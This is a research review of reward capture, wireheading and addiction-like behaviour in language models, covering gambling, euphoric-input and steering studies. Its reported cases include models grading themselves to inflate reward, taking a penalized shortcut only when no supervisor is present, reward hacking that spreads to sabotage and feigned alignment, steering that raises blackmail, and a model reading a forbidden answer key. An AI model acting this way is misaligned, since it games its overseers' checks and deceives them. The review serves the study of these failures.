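In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) had two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer a question and then grade the answer from 0 to 1. The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, judging whether a film review was positive, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. In one version of the training, the grade was the reward. In another, the models graded themselves in response to the same prompt, but the reward came only from an outside check. A control version used only the outside check.

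When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed around 0.05. When the outside check set the reward, Llama earned about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 for summaries when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it was not. More than half of the inflation was therefore overconfidence that this incentive had not caused, though some of it may not be overconfidence, because the outside check scored a summary by its overlap with a reference text, and a good summary can use different words.

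Inflation was only about 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting attribute this to the task being less ambiguous, but higher accuracy also lowers the maximum possible inflation. A model that always gave itself full marks would show inflation of 0.95 if its accuracy was 0.05, and only 0.20 if its accuracy was 0.80.

A model that sets its own reward does best by always giving itself full marks. If full marks always earn 1 and honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1, each honest round gives up at least 1 − r, whatever the discount factor. These models therefore do not meet the preference test for compulsion, because no available option scored higher on the reward they were trained on. Their behavior is wireheading caused by a misspecified reward. The prompt was the same whether or not the grade counted, so a model could not have learned from it that its grade was its reward. Training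 made high grades more probable.

The incentive doesn't explain why Llama mostly abandoned the task, since a good summary with full marks would have earned as much as a bad one. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades. One possible reason for Llama's neglect is that the update credits the answer along with the grade, so a poor summary that happens to precede a high grade becomes more probable, and nothing later corrects this. The training compared each reward with a running average that moved a tenth of the way towards every new reward. Starting from 0.5, that average reaches 0.94 after 20 full marks, so the advantage of another full mark is only 0.06.

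A devaluation test would check whether the models kept inflating the grade after it stopped earning them reward. Researchers would have to penalize inflated grades, because if they only ignored the grade, the models would have no incentive to lower it. They would then compare how quickly the trained models and models without that training learned to grade accurately.

### A shortcut past an absent supervisor

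As with the boat race, Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration for the results in Absent Supervisor, another of their text gridworlds. Working out what each policy should score is helpful here too.

The agent can reach its goal by a short path across a penalized tile or by a longer way round. In the original design, crossing the tile costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. The hidden score, which reflects what the designers want, charges for every crossing. With a maximum of about 40 points, and ignoring the few points that the longer route costs, the two shortcut policies should score as follows:

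| Policy | Training reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always cross | 25 | 10 |
| Cross only when unsupervised | 40 | 25 |

The measured scores match these closely. Two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 on the training reward and 10 on the hidden score. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, although its training had not fully converged. The larger model therefore seems to have found the best policy for its reward, which was to take the shortcut only when it carried no penalty. Metoyer also notes that the exploit in this task scores higher on the reward being optimized.

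The 7-billion-parameter runs, by contrast, seem from their scores to have crossed the tile even when the supervisor was present. If they did, they gave up about 15 points per episode on their own training reward. That would meet the preference test and make them learner failures, like the agents that headed for the water in the island task.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies for the lack of exploration. They replaced GRPO with GiGPO, a variant that also compares individual actions taken from the same position, but the models settled on the same strategies in Absent Supervisor and the island task. Prompting the model to value unexplored areas and question the obvious move delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it. Letting the model see its last ten steps instead of two did not help. A small entropy bonus left the exploits in place, and one ten times larger made the model's output incoherent.

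In Absent Supervisor, no amount of exploration should stop a model from taking a rewarded shortcut when the supervisor is absent. In the island task, finer comparisons can't help a model that never reaches the goal.

Some of the looping also occurs without any training on these boards. Çağatan and Zhao gave the boat race to finished models, again without stating the goal or the reward. GPT-5-mini often stepped on and off one tile, and in one episode it wrote in its reasoning that it had been oscillating just before it did so again. It averaged 9.4 points, compared with about 24 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which sailed laps. Because GPT-5-mini had no information about the score it was losing, its continuing to loop after noticing the repetition may be less compulsive than it sounds. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score, which measures progress round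 the track, rose from −9 to 22. This was still less than half of what the Thinking model achieved without being told.

### When cheating spreads

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement training also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety work and pretending to share its developers' aims, although the training had not rewarded either. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Denison and colleagues, as summarized by Metoyer, language models trained in environments they could game sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward.

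This spread is serious, but it is close to the opposite of narrowing, in which a captured agent does fewer things because one of them is rewarded. These models did new things that earned no reward. Anthropic also found that the misconduct spread much less if the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. Cheating earned the same reward in both cases, so attraction to reward can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the model learned something about what kind of agent it was supposed to be.

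The cheating itself could still be a case of reward capture. To find out, researchers would need to give the model tasks on which an honest solution scored higher than the cheat, and check whether it kept cheating after trying both.

### A slot machine that loses money

The most detailed study of addiction-like behaviour in finished models uses measures from clinical research on gambling. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 and a slot machine that pays three times the bet 30% of the time. Each dollar bet returns 90 cents on average, so stopping immediately leaves the most money on average.

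A game ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose how much to bet, from $5 to $100. The researchers also varied the prompt by adding any combination of five elements: an invitation to set a target, an instruction to maximize reward, a hint about hidden patterns, the size of the payout and the chance of winning. That made 32 prompts, each used in 50 games with fixed bets and 50 with bets the model chose.

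| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Average loss, $10 bets | Average loss, chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | $1.69 | $11.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | $1.60 | $7.41 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $5.34 | $27.00 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | $4.90 | $51.77 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $9.96 | $59.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | $4.25 | $16.99 |

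The rules partly explain the contrast in bankruptcies. With $10 bets, a model can't lose its $100 in fewer than ten rounds, and the chance of losing the first ten in a row is 2.8%. A model that chooses its bets can lose everything on the first one, as happened in 320 of Gemini's 769 bankruptcies with chosen bets. But the models also lost more on average when they chose their bets, and that measure doesn't depend on reaching zero. The expected loss is a tenth of the total amount bet, and LLaMA bet about $570 per game when it could choose, compared with $90 when it couldn't.

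To measure loss-chasing, Lee and colleagues divided each bet by the current balance to get a ratio r, and calculated its relative rise after each loss:

loss-chasing = average of max(0, (r after the loss − r before) / r before)

The ratio of bet to balance rises after a loss even if the bet stays the same. A $10 bet is 10% of $100, and after a loss another $10 bet is 11.1% of $90, a rise of 11%. If the model doubles its bet to $20, the rise is 122%. After a single loss, the ratio rose by an average of 10% when bets were fixed, which is about what this arithmetic predicts, and by 58% when the models chose their bets. When they could choose, the models also bet at least half their balance about a fifth of the time.

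Lee and colleagues call this pattern of choices "addiction-like" and write that the term is "not a claim that an LLM experiences craving or withdrawal".

### The freedom to bet again

Models that chose their bets could also make larger ones, so the researchers ran a control in which both groups had the same maximum. One group had to bet the maximum in every round, and the other could bet any amount up to it. Three models played with all five additions to the prompt. Averaged over the three, the bankruptcy rates were:

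| Maximum bet | Must bet the maximum | May bet less |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| $30 | 4.7% | 42.0% |
| $50 | 33.3% | 55.3% |
| $70 | 7.3% | 52.7% |

At every maximum bet, models went bankrupt more often when they could choose to bet less. This is partly because the two GPT models often refused to play when the fixed bet was large. GPT-4o-mini bet in only 36% of games when every bet had to be $70. Gemini is a better comparison because it played all 50 games under both rules at that maximum. With fixed bets, it played about three rounds per game and went bankrupt in 20% of games. With free choice, it made smaller bets but played about six rounds per game and went bankrupt in 62%.

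The result depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers removed the five additions to the prompt, neither GPT model went bankrupt at any maximum under either rule. Gemini went bankrupt more often with free choice at two of the four maximums and less often at the other two. So for these three models, the freedom to choose a bet raised the risk of bankruptcy mainly when the prompt also discussed targets, patterns and payouts.

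Lee and colleagues then separated the freedoms by giving LLaMA-3.1-8B one more of them at a time.

| Who sets the bet | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Rounds per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model, once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

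The model went bankrupt much more often when it could change its bet each round. A separate experiment found the same increase for LLaMA, from 6% to 82%, and a smaller one for Gemma, from 1% to 15%. LLaMA placed a bet in only 56 of its 100 fixed-bet games in that experiment, so part of the difference comes from whether it started playing.

The researchers conclude that free choice of bet size makes loss-chasing possible, but persistence alone could explain much of the effect. A gambler who started with $100 and bet $25 every time would have a 59% chance of going bankrupt within 16 rounds. LLaMA's biggest change was that it kept playing instead of quitting. The rules may have contributed to this, because after losing a $70 bet it had only $30 left. Under the fixed rule it could only stop or bet all $30, while with free choice it could continue with a bet that looked moderate.

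Lee and colleagues also changed the bets by altering the internal activity of the two open models. They calculated the average difference in a model's activity between bold and cautious bets. Adding this difference while the model was deciding made its bets larger, and removing the same component made them smaller. Adding a different pattern, which helped predict how aggressively the model would bet, had no effect. The first pattern was derived from the bets themselves, so it could represent wanting, a belief about the odds or a tendency to name large numbers.

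### Mistakes, targets and instructions

Someone who gambles compulsively may know that the game is a losing one, but many of these models may have lacked that knowledge. Claude wrote in one reply that, with a triple payout, "even occasional wins can quickly recover losses", which is false when wins come 30% of the time. Even when the prompt stated both the payout and the odds and the models could choose their bets freely, GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in 25% of games, Claude in 32% and LLaMA in 79%. However, these prompts also tended to contain more of the other additions. Among prompts with the same number of additions, those that stated the payout and odds had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower.

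In another experiment, the researchers told the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. Continuing to bet after this message is a stronger sign of compulsion than betting without it. When the models could choose any bet up to $70, the message reduced bankruptcies from 32% to 2% for Gemini and from 15% to zero for Gemma. Their betting looks like a mistake that accurate information corrected. LLaMA's rate fell from 82% to 47%, so it still lost everything in nearly half its games. It might be attracted to betting, or, as an 8-billion-parameter model, it might have difficulty acting on what it has just read. It would help to separate these explanations if researchers asked the model to calculate the average return before each bet and counted only the games in which it got this right.

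In a second task, the models could leave with their money or choose among three investments, each with an average loss of 10%. One had a 50% chance of returning 1.8 times the stake, one a 25% chance of returning 3.6 times, and one a 10% chance of returning 9 times. Asking a model to set itself a target roughly doubled bankruptcies, from 19% to 36%, while telling it to maximize reward made no clear difference.

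Models with a target also chose the riskiest investment more often, and by a strict count they raised the target during play in 25–37% of games. Clinicians treat a stopping point that keeps moving as a warning sign in human gamblers. But once a model has a high target, taking bigger risks can be rational. On the slot machine, a player with $100 who wants $300 has a 30% chance of getting there by betting everything once, but only about an 8% chance with $10 bets. The models' mistake was to adopt the target, as the prompt had suggested, in a game that loses money on average.

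The effect of targets on bankruptcy was also uneven. It was large for the four commercial models but only 2 percentage points for the two open ones combined, which could have been chance. All six models are small or old by current standards, so these rates are weak evidence of how often newer ones would gamble this way.

### Images built to be preferred

In *AI Wellbeing* (2026), researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tried to create something like a drug for language models. They developed inputs called euphorics that a model would prefer to almost anything else. They first had models choose between many pairs of experiences and used the choices to give each experience a preference score. Then they adjusted an input step by step to raise its score.

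Images suit this method because pixel values can change by tiny amounts. *AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the research, describes an image that started as random noise and was adjusted over 500 rounds. For Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, a model that accepts images and text, the image's score passed that of the best natural image by about round 75. People see only coloured noise in the finished images, but the models describe kittens, pandas, smiling faces and gardens. The models ranked these images above 97–100% of 644 written descriptions, including ones of a cure for cancer and the end of world hunger.

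The researchers also made written euphorics, including one that describes sunlight through leaves, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. In what the Center for AI Safety calls contrived settings, models chose such a text over saving a human life. These choices were hypothetical, so the models gave up nothing by making them, and the text came from a search for whatever would win such comparisons. The result is therefore not clear evidence that models would give up something better for a euphoric. It may instead show that the method can fool a model's judgement, as small changes to an image can make a classifier mistake one object for another. This interpretation also helps to explain why an image optimized for one model has little or no effect on others.

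### Going back to the same option

The claim of addiction rests mainly on a game with four options that looked alike. One led to euphoric images, one to natural images that the model liked, one to natural images that it disliked, and one to "dysphoric" images optimized to be avoided. The model had to try each option once and could then choose freely. Choosing at random would lead to the euphoric images 25% of the time. Over 100 rounds, according to the walk-through, the three models tested chose them far more often:

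| Model | Rounds in which it chose the euphoric images |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 82% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 78% |

The Center for AI Safety calls this "strong and repetitive drug-seeking behavior". But someone choosing sensibly would repeat the choice even more often, so the repetition is not evidence of addiction. The researchers had built the euphoric images to be the model's favourites. Anyone who tried each of the four options once, clearly preferred one and wanted nothing else would choose it every time after that, for a total of at least 97 of 100 rounds.

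For the preference test, the game would need a better alternative that the model passed up. Researchers could add a scored task alongside the four options, deduct points for each visit to the euphoric images, and tell the model that only the score matters. For the devaluation test, they could replace the euphoric images with plain noise halfway through. A model that chooses soundly should leave after seeing the noise a few times.

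A second experiment comes closer to measuring what models will give up for a reward. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, reports that models that had seen euphorics became more willing to carry out requests they would normally refuse if the researchers promised further exposure. Complying meant acting against their training, but *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* puts the increase in compliance at generally no more than 10 percentage points, and under 5 in most cases. Responding to an offered reward is also ordinary behaviour, and the small increase suggests that the images had a weak effect compared with the models' trained tendency to refuse.

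Wanting and liking also increased together in these results, so far as the measures capture either, whereas Robinson and Berridge describe a growing gap between the two in addiction. When models saw the optimized images, their ratings of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their writing became more positive.

It is uncertain whether the choices and ratings reflect even a state that works like pleasure. Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that they could come from preferences or value judgements alone, or from role-play, as when an actor keeps track of a character's pain without feeling it. Similarly, the philosopher Jeff Sebo suggested to Gioino that the model might be representing what a helpful assistant would feel.

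### Reinforcement or imitation?

Neither the gambling study nor the work on euphorics isolates reinforcement training as a cause, because neither compared a model's behaviour before and after training on reward. Both used finished models that had already learned from human text and from further training on how to respond. The models' weights were also fixed during the games, so anything a model learned about the slot machine or the four options lasted only for that game. The experiments therefore had no equivalent of the lasting sensitization that repeated drug use can cause.

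Imitation is a serious alternative explanation for the gambling. People have written a lot about gamblers who chase their losses, and a prompt that puts the model in a casino and counts its consecutive losses could lead it to continue that kind of story. Some replies do mention cold streaks and winning the money back. Lee and colleagues tested whether models would copy an example in the prompt by including a sample game in which the player either stayed cautious or kept raising the bet. Only one of six combinations of commercial model and betting rule showed a clear effect. When Gemini could choose its bets, it went bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the reckless one, though an arithmetical error in the examples may explain part of this difference. The test suggests that the models were not simply copying their prompts, but it cannot rule out imitation of patterns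 they had learned earlier from human text.

The investment task doesn't involve a casino, which counts slightly against role-play as a complete explanation, although people also write about reckless investors. A better test would present the same odds in neutral terms, such as a choice between numbered buttons, to one model at several stages of its training. If the behavior came only from stories about gamblers in the training text, losses should be heavy before any reinforcement training and should shrink under the neutral description. Losses should grow over the course of reinforcement training if that training were responsible.

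The euphoric images are harder to explain as imitation, since no human text describes a longing for coloured static. But the search would have found whatever raised the score, so the images don't show whether the underlying preferences came from human writing, reward or a quirk of the part of the model that processes images. Richard Ren, one of the researchers, told Gioino that models also show traits nobody is likely to have trained into them, such as preferring a smaller sum now to a larger one later. People have that preference too, so a model could have learned it from their writing.

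Of the language-model experiments described here, only those that included training can show that reward caused a behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao tested their models before and after training. Before training, all four sizes scored near the bottom of the scale in the boat race and Absent Supervisor, with no sign of the gap between reward and hidden score that appeared later. Africa and Ting changed only whether the grade counted. Reward clearly caused the behaviour in both studies, and in most runs the behaviour was also a good way to earn reward.

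## Have wanting and liking been told apart inside language models?

A language model's choices alone can't show whether it is drawn to something, has judged it to be good or is imitating a person who wants it. Researchers can also examine and change the model's internal activity. No study has yet separated wanting from liking by doing so, but several have found internal states that affect what models choose or how they evaluate their own progress.

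### What a separation would require

To separate wanting from liking in a language model, researchers would need to find one internal state that changes how strongly the model pursues an outcome but not how it evaluates it, and another that does the reverse. Finding only one of these states would be weak evidence, because the measure that didn't change might be less sensitive.

*Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (Campero, 2024) describes a version of the distinction in which liking corresponds to the critic, which estimates value, and wanting corresponds to the actor, which chooses actions. The two can diverge, as when the CoinRun agent ran straight through the spot to which its critic assigned the highest value. But GRPO trains a language model without a critic, so any such division would have to form inside the network.

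Researchers usually look for it among directions. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of thousands of numbers, h, and a direction v is a fixed pattern across that list. A probe measures how much of the pattern is present. Steering adds more of it:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. A probe can show that information is present, but only an intervention such as steering tests whether it affects behaviour.

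### A signal for whether things are going well

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained models in a text maze built from emoji with no obvious good or bad associations. Stepping on one emoji brought a reward, on another a penalty, and on a third a very small penalty. They averaged a model's activity on routes that ended at the rewarded emoji and subtracted the average for other routes. They did the same for the punished emoji, and the two directions were nearly opposite.

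The subtraction itself creates some of that opposition. If the three kinds of ending were equally different from one another, the directions would still have a cosine similarity of −0.5, where −1 means exactly opposite. In *How's it going?*, a summary of the work, Han describes a stricter check that subtracts only the neutral routes. Equally different endings would then give +0.5, but the actual directions were still nearly opposite.

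Steering towards the punished direction made the models less confident in their answers, more likely to refuse requests and prone to loops of self-correction. Steering towards the rewarded direction had the opposite effects. The same axis distinguished right from wrong answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Han and colleagues call it a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals, and they do not claim that the model experiences anything.

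This axis existed before the maze training. Directions taken from a maze-trained model had the same steering effects in a model that had never seen the maze, and most of the effects persisted when supervised training replaced reinforcement learning. Reward seems to have linked the emoji to a general distinction between success and failure that the model already had.

This is closer to evaluation than to pursuit, since the researchers did not test whether steering made a model seek more of anything. Han also mentions that, outside the maze, the model did not seem to "like" the emoji it had learned to reach, though nobody has studied this apparent null result rigorously. It could be a sign of wanting without liking, but only if the model still pursued the emoji outside the maze. If it did not, a habit confined to the maze would explain the result.

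*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) found a similar direction without training a model on reward. It used 300 written games in which a player guesses a hidden rule from feedback of +1 or −1, and compared the model's activity just before and just after the text satisfied the rule. On competition mathematics problems, steering the model towards high value made it persist with its approach, and steering it towards low value made it backtrack.

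They also trained 50 copies of the model to prefer one word each, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The preferred word had the highest internal value among the options in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% afterwards. When told to use their preferred word in naming parts of a program, the trained models wrote fewer explanatory comments, as they did under steering towards high value. This suggests that training could reduce exploration by making a favoured behaviour raise the signal for being on the right track, which leads the model to check its work less.

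However, raising the internal value of an option in the prompt did not make the model choose that option more often. Jiang and colleagues interpret the axis as the model's confidence in its own course of action, not as the desirability of the word. Liking is a response to an outcome, so although this result resembles evaluation without pursuit, it may not show liking without wanting.

### Directions that change what a model chooses

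The clearest effect on pursuit comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had two models choose which of two tasks to complete, over and over, and gave each task a score, or utility, that best explained the choices. They then trained a probe to predict these scores from the model's internal activity:

predicted utility = w · h + b

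The pattern w is the preference vector. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the measured scores at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

In Gemma, the researchers added the vector to the words describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other. Varying this steering moved the model's rate of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The same methods produced no comparable change in Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's choices even better than Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's architecture, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, may respond differently to steering. Williams notes that removing the direction from Gemma left its ordinary choices essentially unchanged, so the vector is at most part of what produces them.

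The vector also reflects the character the model is playing. When Gemma played its normal role as an assistant, its harmful responses scored 4.5 points lower than harmless ones on the same topics. When it was prompted to play an evil character, its harmful responses scored 1.2 points higher. This reversal did not appear with a control probe that used only a separate model's representation of the text.

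The preference vector is the best current candidate for something like wanting, because it can change the model's choices. But Gilg and colleagues did not measure whether steering also changed how the model responded to the chosen task while doing it. If the vector changed both the choice and the response, it would be a single valuation of the kind Rolls describes.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) separated the internal state from the moment of choice. They used passages about states such as contentment and dread to build a direction for valence, which is how good or bad a state is. A model then described two meaningless "zones", such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each. In the most careful version, the model wrote all the descriptions without steering. The researchers then had it reread them, steered it along the valence direction only during the passages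 about one zone, and turned steering off before asking where it wanted to continue.

The words were therefore identical in every condition. The only difference lay in the cache, where a model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed. The researchers measured preference as

m = ln p(steered zone) − ln p(other zone)

so a rise of 1 in m multiplies the odds of choosing the steered zone by about 2.7. Positive steering raised m and negative steering lowered it, with larger doses having larger effects. Five of seven models showed a robust effect. When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed, so steering had not merely made one name easier to produce.

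The effect resembles an animal's preference for a place where it once received a drug, except that it didn't depend on who had been there. When the text described visits by a person called Maya, steering those passages moved the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits had (ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested). Steering also changed the model's prediction of what a third person, who had visited neither zone, would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the hidden state mostly becomes a value attached to the zone. That value could be a judgement that the zone is good, without the model having any state that is good or bad for it.

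In another experiment, the researchers gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, tools to apply or remove the steering. It removed strong negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with 7% for random directions and 4–5% for positive steering. It seldom applied positive steering to itself, doing so in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when the researchers had imposed no steering, a difference that could be chance. This low rate counts against a general drive to wirehead. The removals look like relief-seeking, but the model could also read the gloomy text it had written under steering and may have been correcting a fault in it.

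The distinction between wanting and liking matters for interpreting *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), which found a direction in 25 models that responds to harm aimed at the model. The researchers later changed the end of the title from "act to relieve it" to "Act on It", and they now cite a replication called *Steering, not relief-seeking*. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering along this direction raised harmful choices from 0–4% to 25–75%, even when the harmful option offered the model nothing, so the prospect of relief can't explain the choices in those cases.

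### Did reward training create the link?

Berg and Kaiser compared versions of OLMo saved at different stages of training. The model's valence direction hardly changed after the first stage, when it learned to predict text. But hidden valence had almost no effect on the model's choices at the end of that stage, a small effect after training on example answers, and nearly its full effect after DPO. The final stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, reduced the effect slightly.

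Butlin, who co-wrote the work on the preference vector, thinks such evaluative states in language models come more from modelling characters than from reinforcement learning. The OLMo results are compatible with this view, because DPO teaches a model which answers its assistant character should give. The results also make it harder to attribute the link to repeated reward, as a parallel with sensitization would require.

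### Preferences that do not produce effort

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or enacting different policies. The choices were consistent enough that rankings fitted to them predicted 94% of new choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for a supposed competition. They were told that a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if their entry won. Other language models compared the entries without seeing what was at stake.

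| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models' own preferences had no detectable effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, where 50% means no difference, so any effect was probably small. The result with pleas for effort shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognize it.

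This only partly resembles the liking without wanting seen in rats without dopamine, which enjoyed sugar but didn't go and get it. Zhou and Ackerman measured the models' preferences through choices, which are already a form of pursuit. No outcome ever arrived, so there was no response to it that could count as liking. They found a gap between choice and effort, which can also diverge in rats. The models may also have had no reason to treat the sponsor's promise as real.

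Preferences affect behaviour when they concern what the model will do next. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks they then had to perform, and found stable preferences that were stronger in more capable models. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) report that a model sometimes passed up an option that would have made it more efficient at its task, but they acknowledge that earnings and preferred content may not have really conflicted in some of its choices. Together, these studies suggest that a model's preferences can guide which activity it chooses without making it work harder for a distant result.

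### Valence, judgement or role-play?

Williams raises the same alternatives here as for the euphoric images: preferences, value judgements and role-play. The functional welfare axis, for example, may represent an estimate of progress, which need not be pleasant or unpleasant. A chess player can calmly track who is winning, and someone close to a goal may feel more anxious instead of happier.

Role-play is hard to rule out because models use much of the same internal representation for themselves and for others. Williams cites research at Anthropic that found the same representations of emotion active whether the emotion belonged to the assistant, the user or a fictional character. The reversal of the preference vector in an evil character also fits role-play. Some philosophers reply that the preferences belong to the character rather than the underlying network. If so, a change in preferences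 when the character changes would not show that the preferences were pretence.

Williams's other main objection is that researchers have barely tested whether these states make a model seek more of what feels good and less of what feels bad. The closest attempt Williams found came from the Center for AI Safety, which gave models a way to end conversations. The models tended to end conversations more often when they were of a kind the models rated as less happy. But a model that had learned which topics are inappropriate might both end conversations about them and rate those conversations poorly. The researchers also did not change the internal state to see whether the model would then end the conversation.

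Berg and Kaiser's study, which appeared four weeks after this critique, answers part of it, because they induced the state directly and the model acted to remove it. The study leaves the rest unanswered because the model did not seek the positive state, and the results with Maya fit a value judgement at least as well as a feeling.

Jhaveri and colleagues reply that such states are worth studying because they predict behaviour, whatever their moral status. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* also defends the concept as useful. Jhaveri and colleagues cite an experiment in which steering a model towards desperation raised its rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. In their own tests, which used no steering, repeatedly rejecting Gemma's answers made it express more frustration and raised its rate of reading a forbidden answer key by 38 percentage points.

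They propose three conditions for attributing such a state. Several measures of it should agree, it should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and a model trained to have less of it should still behave differently when given the same conversation history. Gemma met the third condition in their preliminary results. After training on its own narrated solutions, it showed less frustration and broke fewer rules. They accept that states arising naturally are weaker than those produced by steering.

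The reply works for predicting misconduct, but it doesn't separate wanting from liking. A single measure of frustration could combine a poor evaluation of progress with a stronger urge to finish. Looking for the answer key could also be a direct response to the information that previous answers were wrong. Valence also isn't always the useful predictor. Williams notes that in the blackmail experiment, steering towards either happiness or sadness reduced the rate of blackmail.

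### How to test the separation directly

A direct test could use a text game in which neutral symbols lead to different outcomes. Researchers would measure pursuit by recording how often the model chose each symbol and how many points it would give up to reach the outcome. To measure evaluation, they would sometimes deliver the outcome regardless of the model's choice, much as experimenters ran sugar into a rat's mouth. Judges blind to the condition could rate the model's next response, and a probe trained on unrelated successes and failures could provide a second measure.

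The researchers would then steer at two different moments. The preference vector is a natural candidate for steering when the symbol appears, and the functional welfare axis for steering when the outcome arrives. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Steering at the symbol | Steering at the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Separate wanting and liking | Pursuit changes, evaluation does not | Evaluation changes, immediate pursuit does not |
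| One shared valuation | Both change | Both change |
| Habit tied to the symbol | Choices change, but not the price paid by a new route | No immediate change in pursuit |

The experiment would need measures that are independent of the steering direction, since adding a pattern automatically raises the reading of any probe for that pattern. It would also need to remove each direction to check whether the model normally relies on it. Controls should include random directions, outcomes that happen to someone else, and several characters.

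Liking could still affect later pursuit through learning. Williams proposes testing this in the emoji maze with a model that has never trained there. After each move, researchers would steer the model up or down the functional welfare axis, as a reward or penalty would, without giving it any verbal feedback. If the model sought the right emoji after steering stopped, and switched when researchers reversed the pattern, the axis would be acting as a teaching signal, which is the role Dayan gives to liking.

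To look for something like addiction, researchers would repeat the game at several points during reward training. Incentive sensitization predicts that the amount the model gives up to get the outcome should keep rising while its response to receiving it stays level or falls. If both rose together, the model would simply have come to value the outcome more.

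## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

An agent that has stopped sampling a better option needs a way to find it again, but if the agent's fixation earns more reward than the alternative, developers need to change the reward. Most published remedies address lost exploration, which is easy to monitor because developers can log entropy at every training step.

### Paying the agent to stay uncertain

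The oldest remedy adds the policy's entropy H to what the agent maximizes:

average reward + βH

The coefficient β sets the size of the bonus. For a single choice, the best policy under this objective is

π*(a) = exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the earlier formula for a penalty on leaving a reference policy, with a reference that gives every action the same probability. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also pays the bonus for entropy at later steps, so the agent earns more by reaching states where it has several good options.

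The bonus suits small games better than language. Suppose one action earns 1 and every other action earns 0. The formula gives these shares for the best action:

| β | 4 possible moves | 150,000 possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 99.97% |
| 0.06 | over 99.99% | 99.1% |
| 0.08 | over 99.99% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 13% |

Because so many wrong tokens are available, a small increase in β is enough to make a harmless bonus produce incoherent text. Most tokens affect the final reward much less than in this example, so in practice the text becomes incoherent at far smaller values of β. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* also attributes the problem to the huge number of possible outputs, few of which are good.

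The bonus has produced conflicting results even with the same starting model. Using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Xu and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 26.7% with plain GRPO to 31.7%, but Chen and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 24.4% to 21.6%. In Xu and colleagues' run, entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps and the answers became much longer. Given 32 attempts, the model trained with the bonus solved 50.1% of the AIME problems, compared with 59.8% for plain GRPO, so the extra variety did not help it find solutions.

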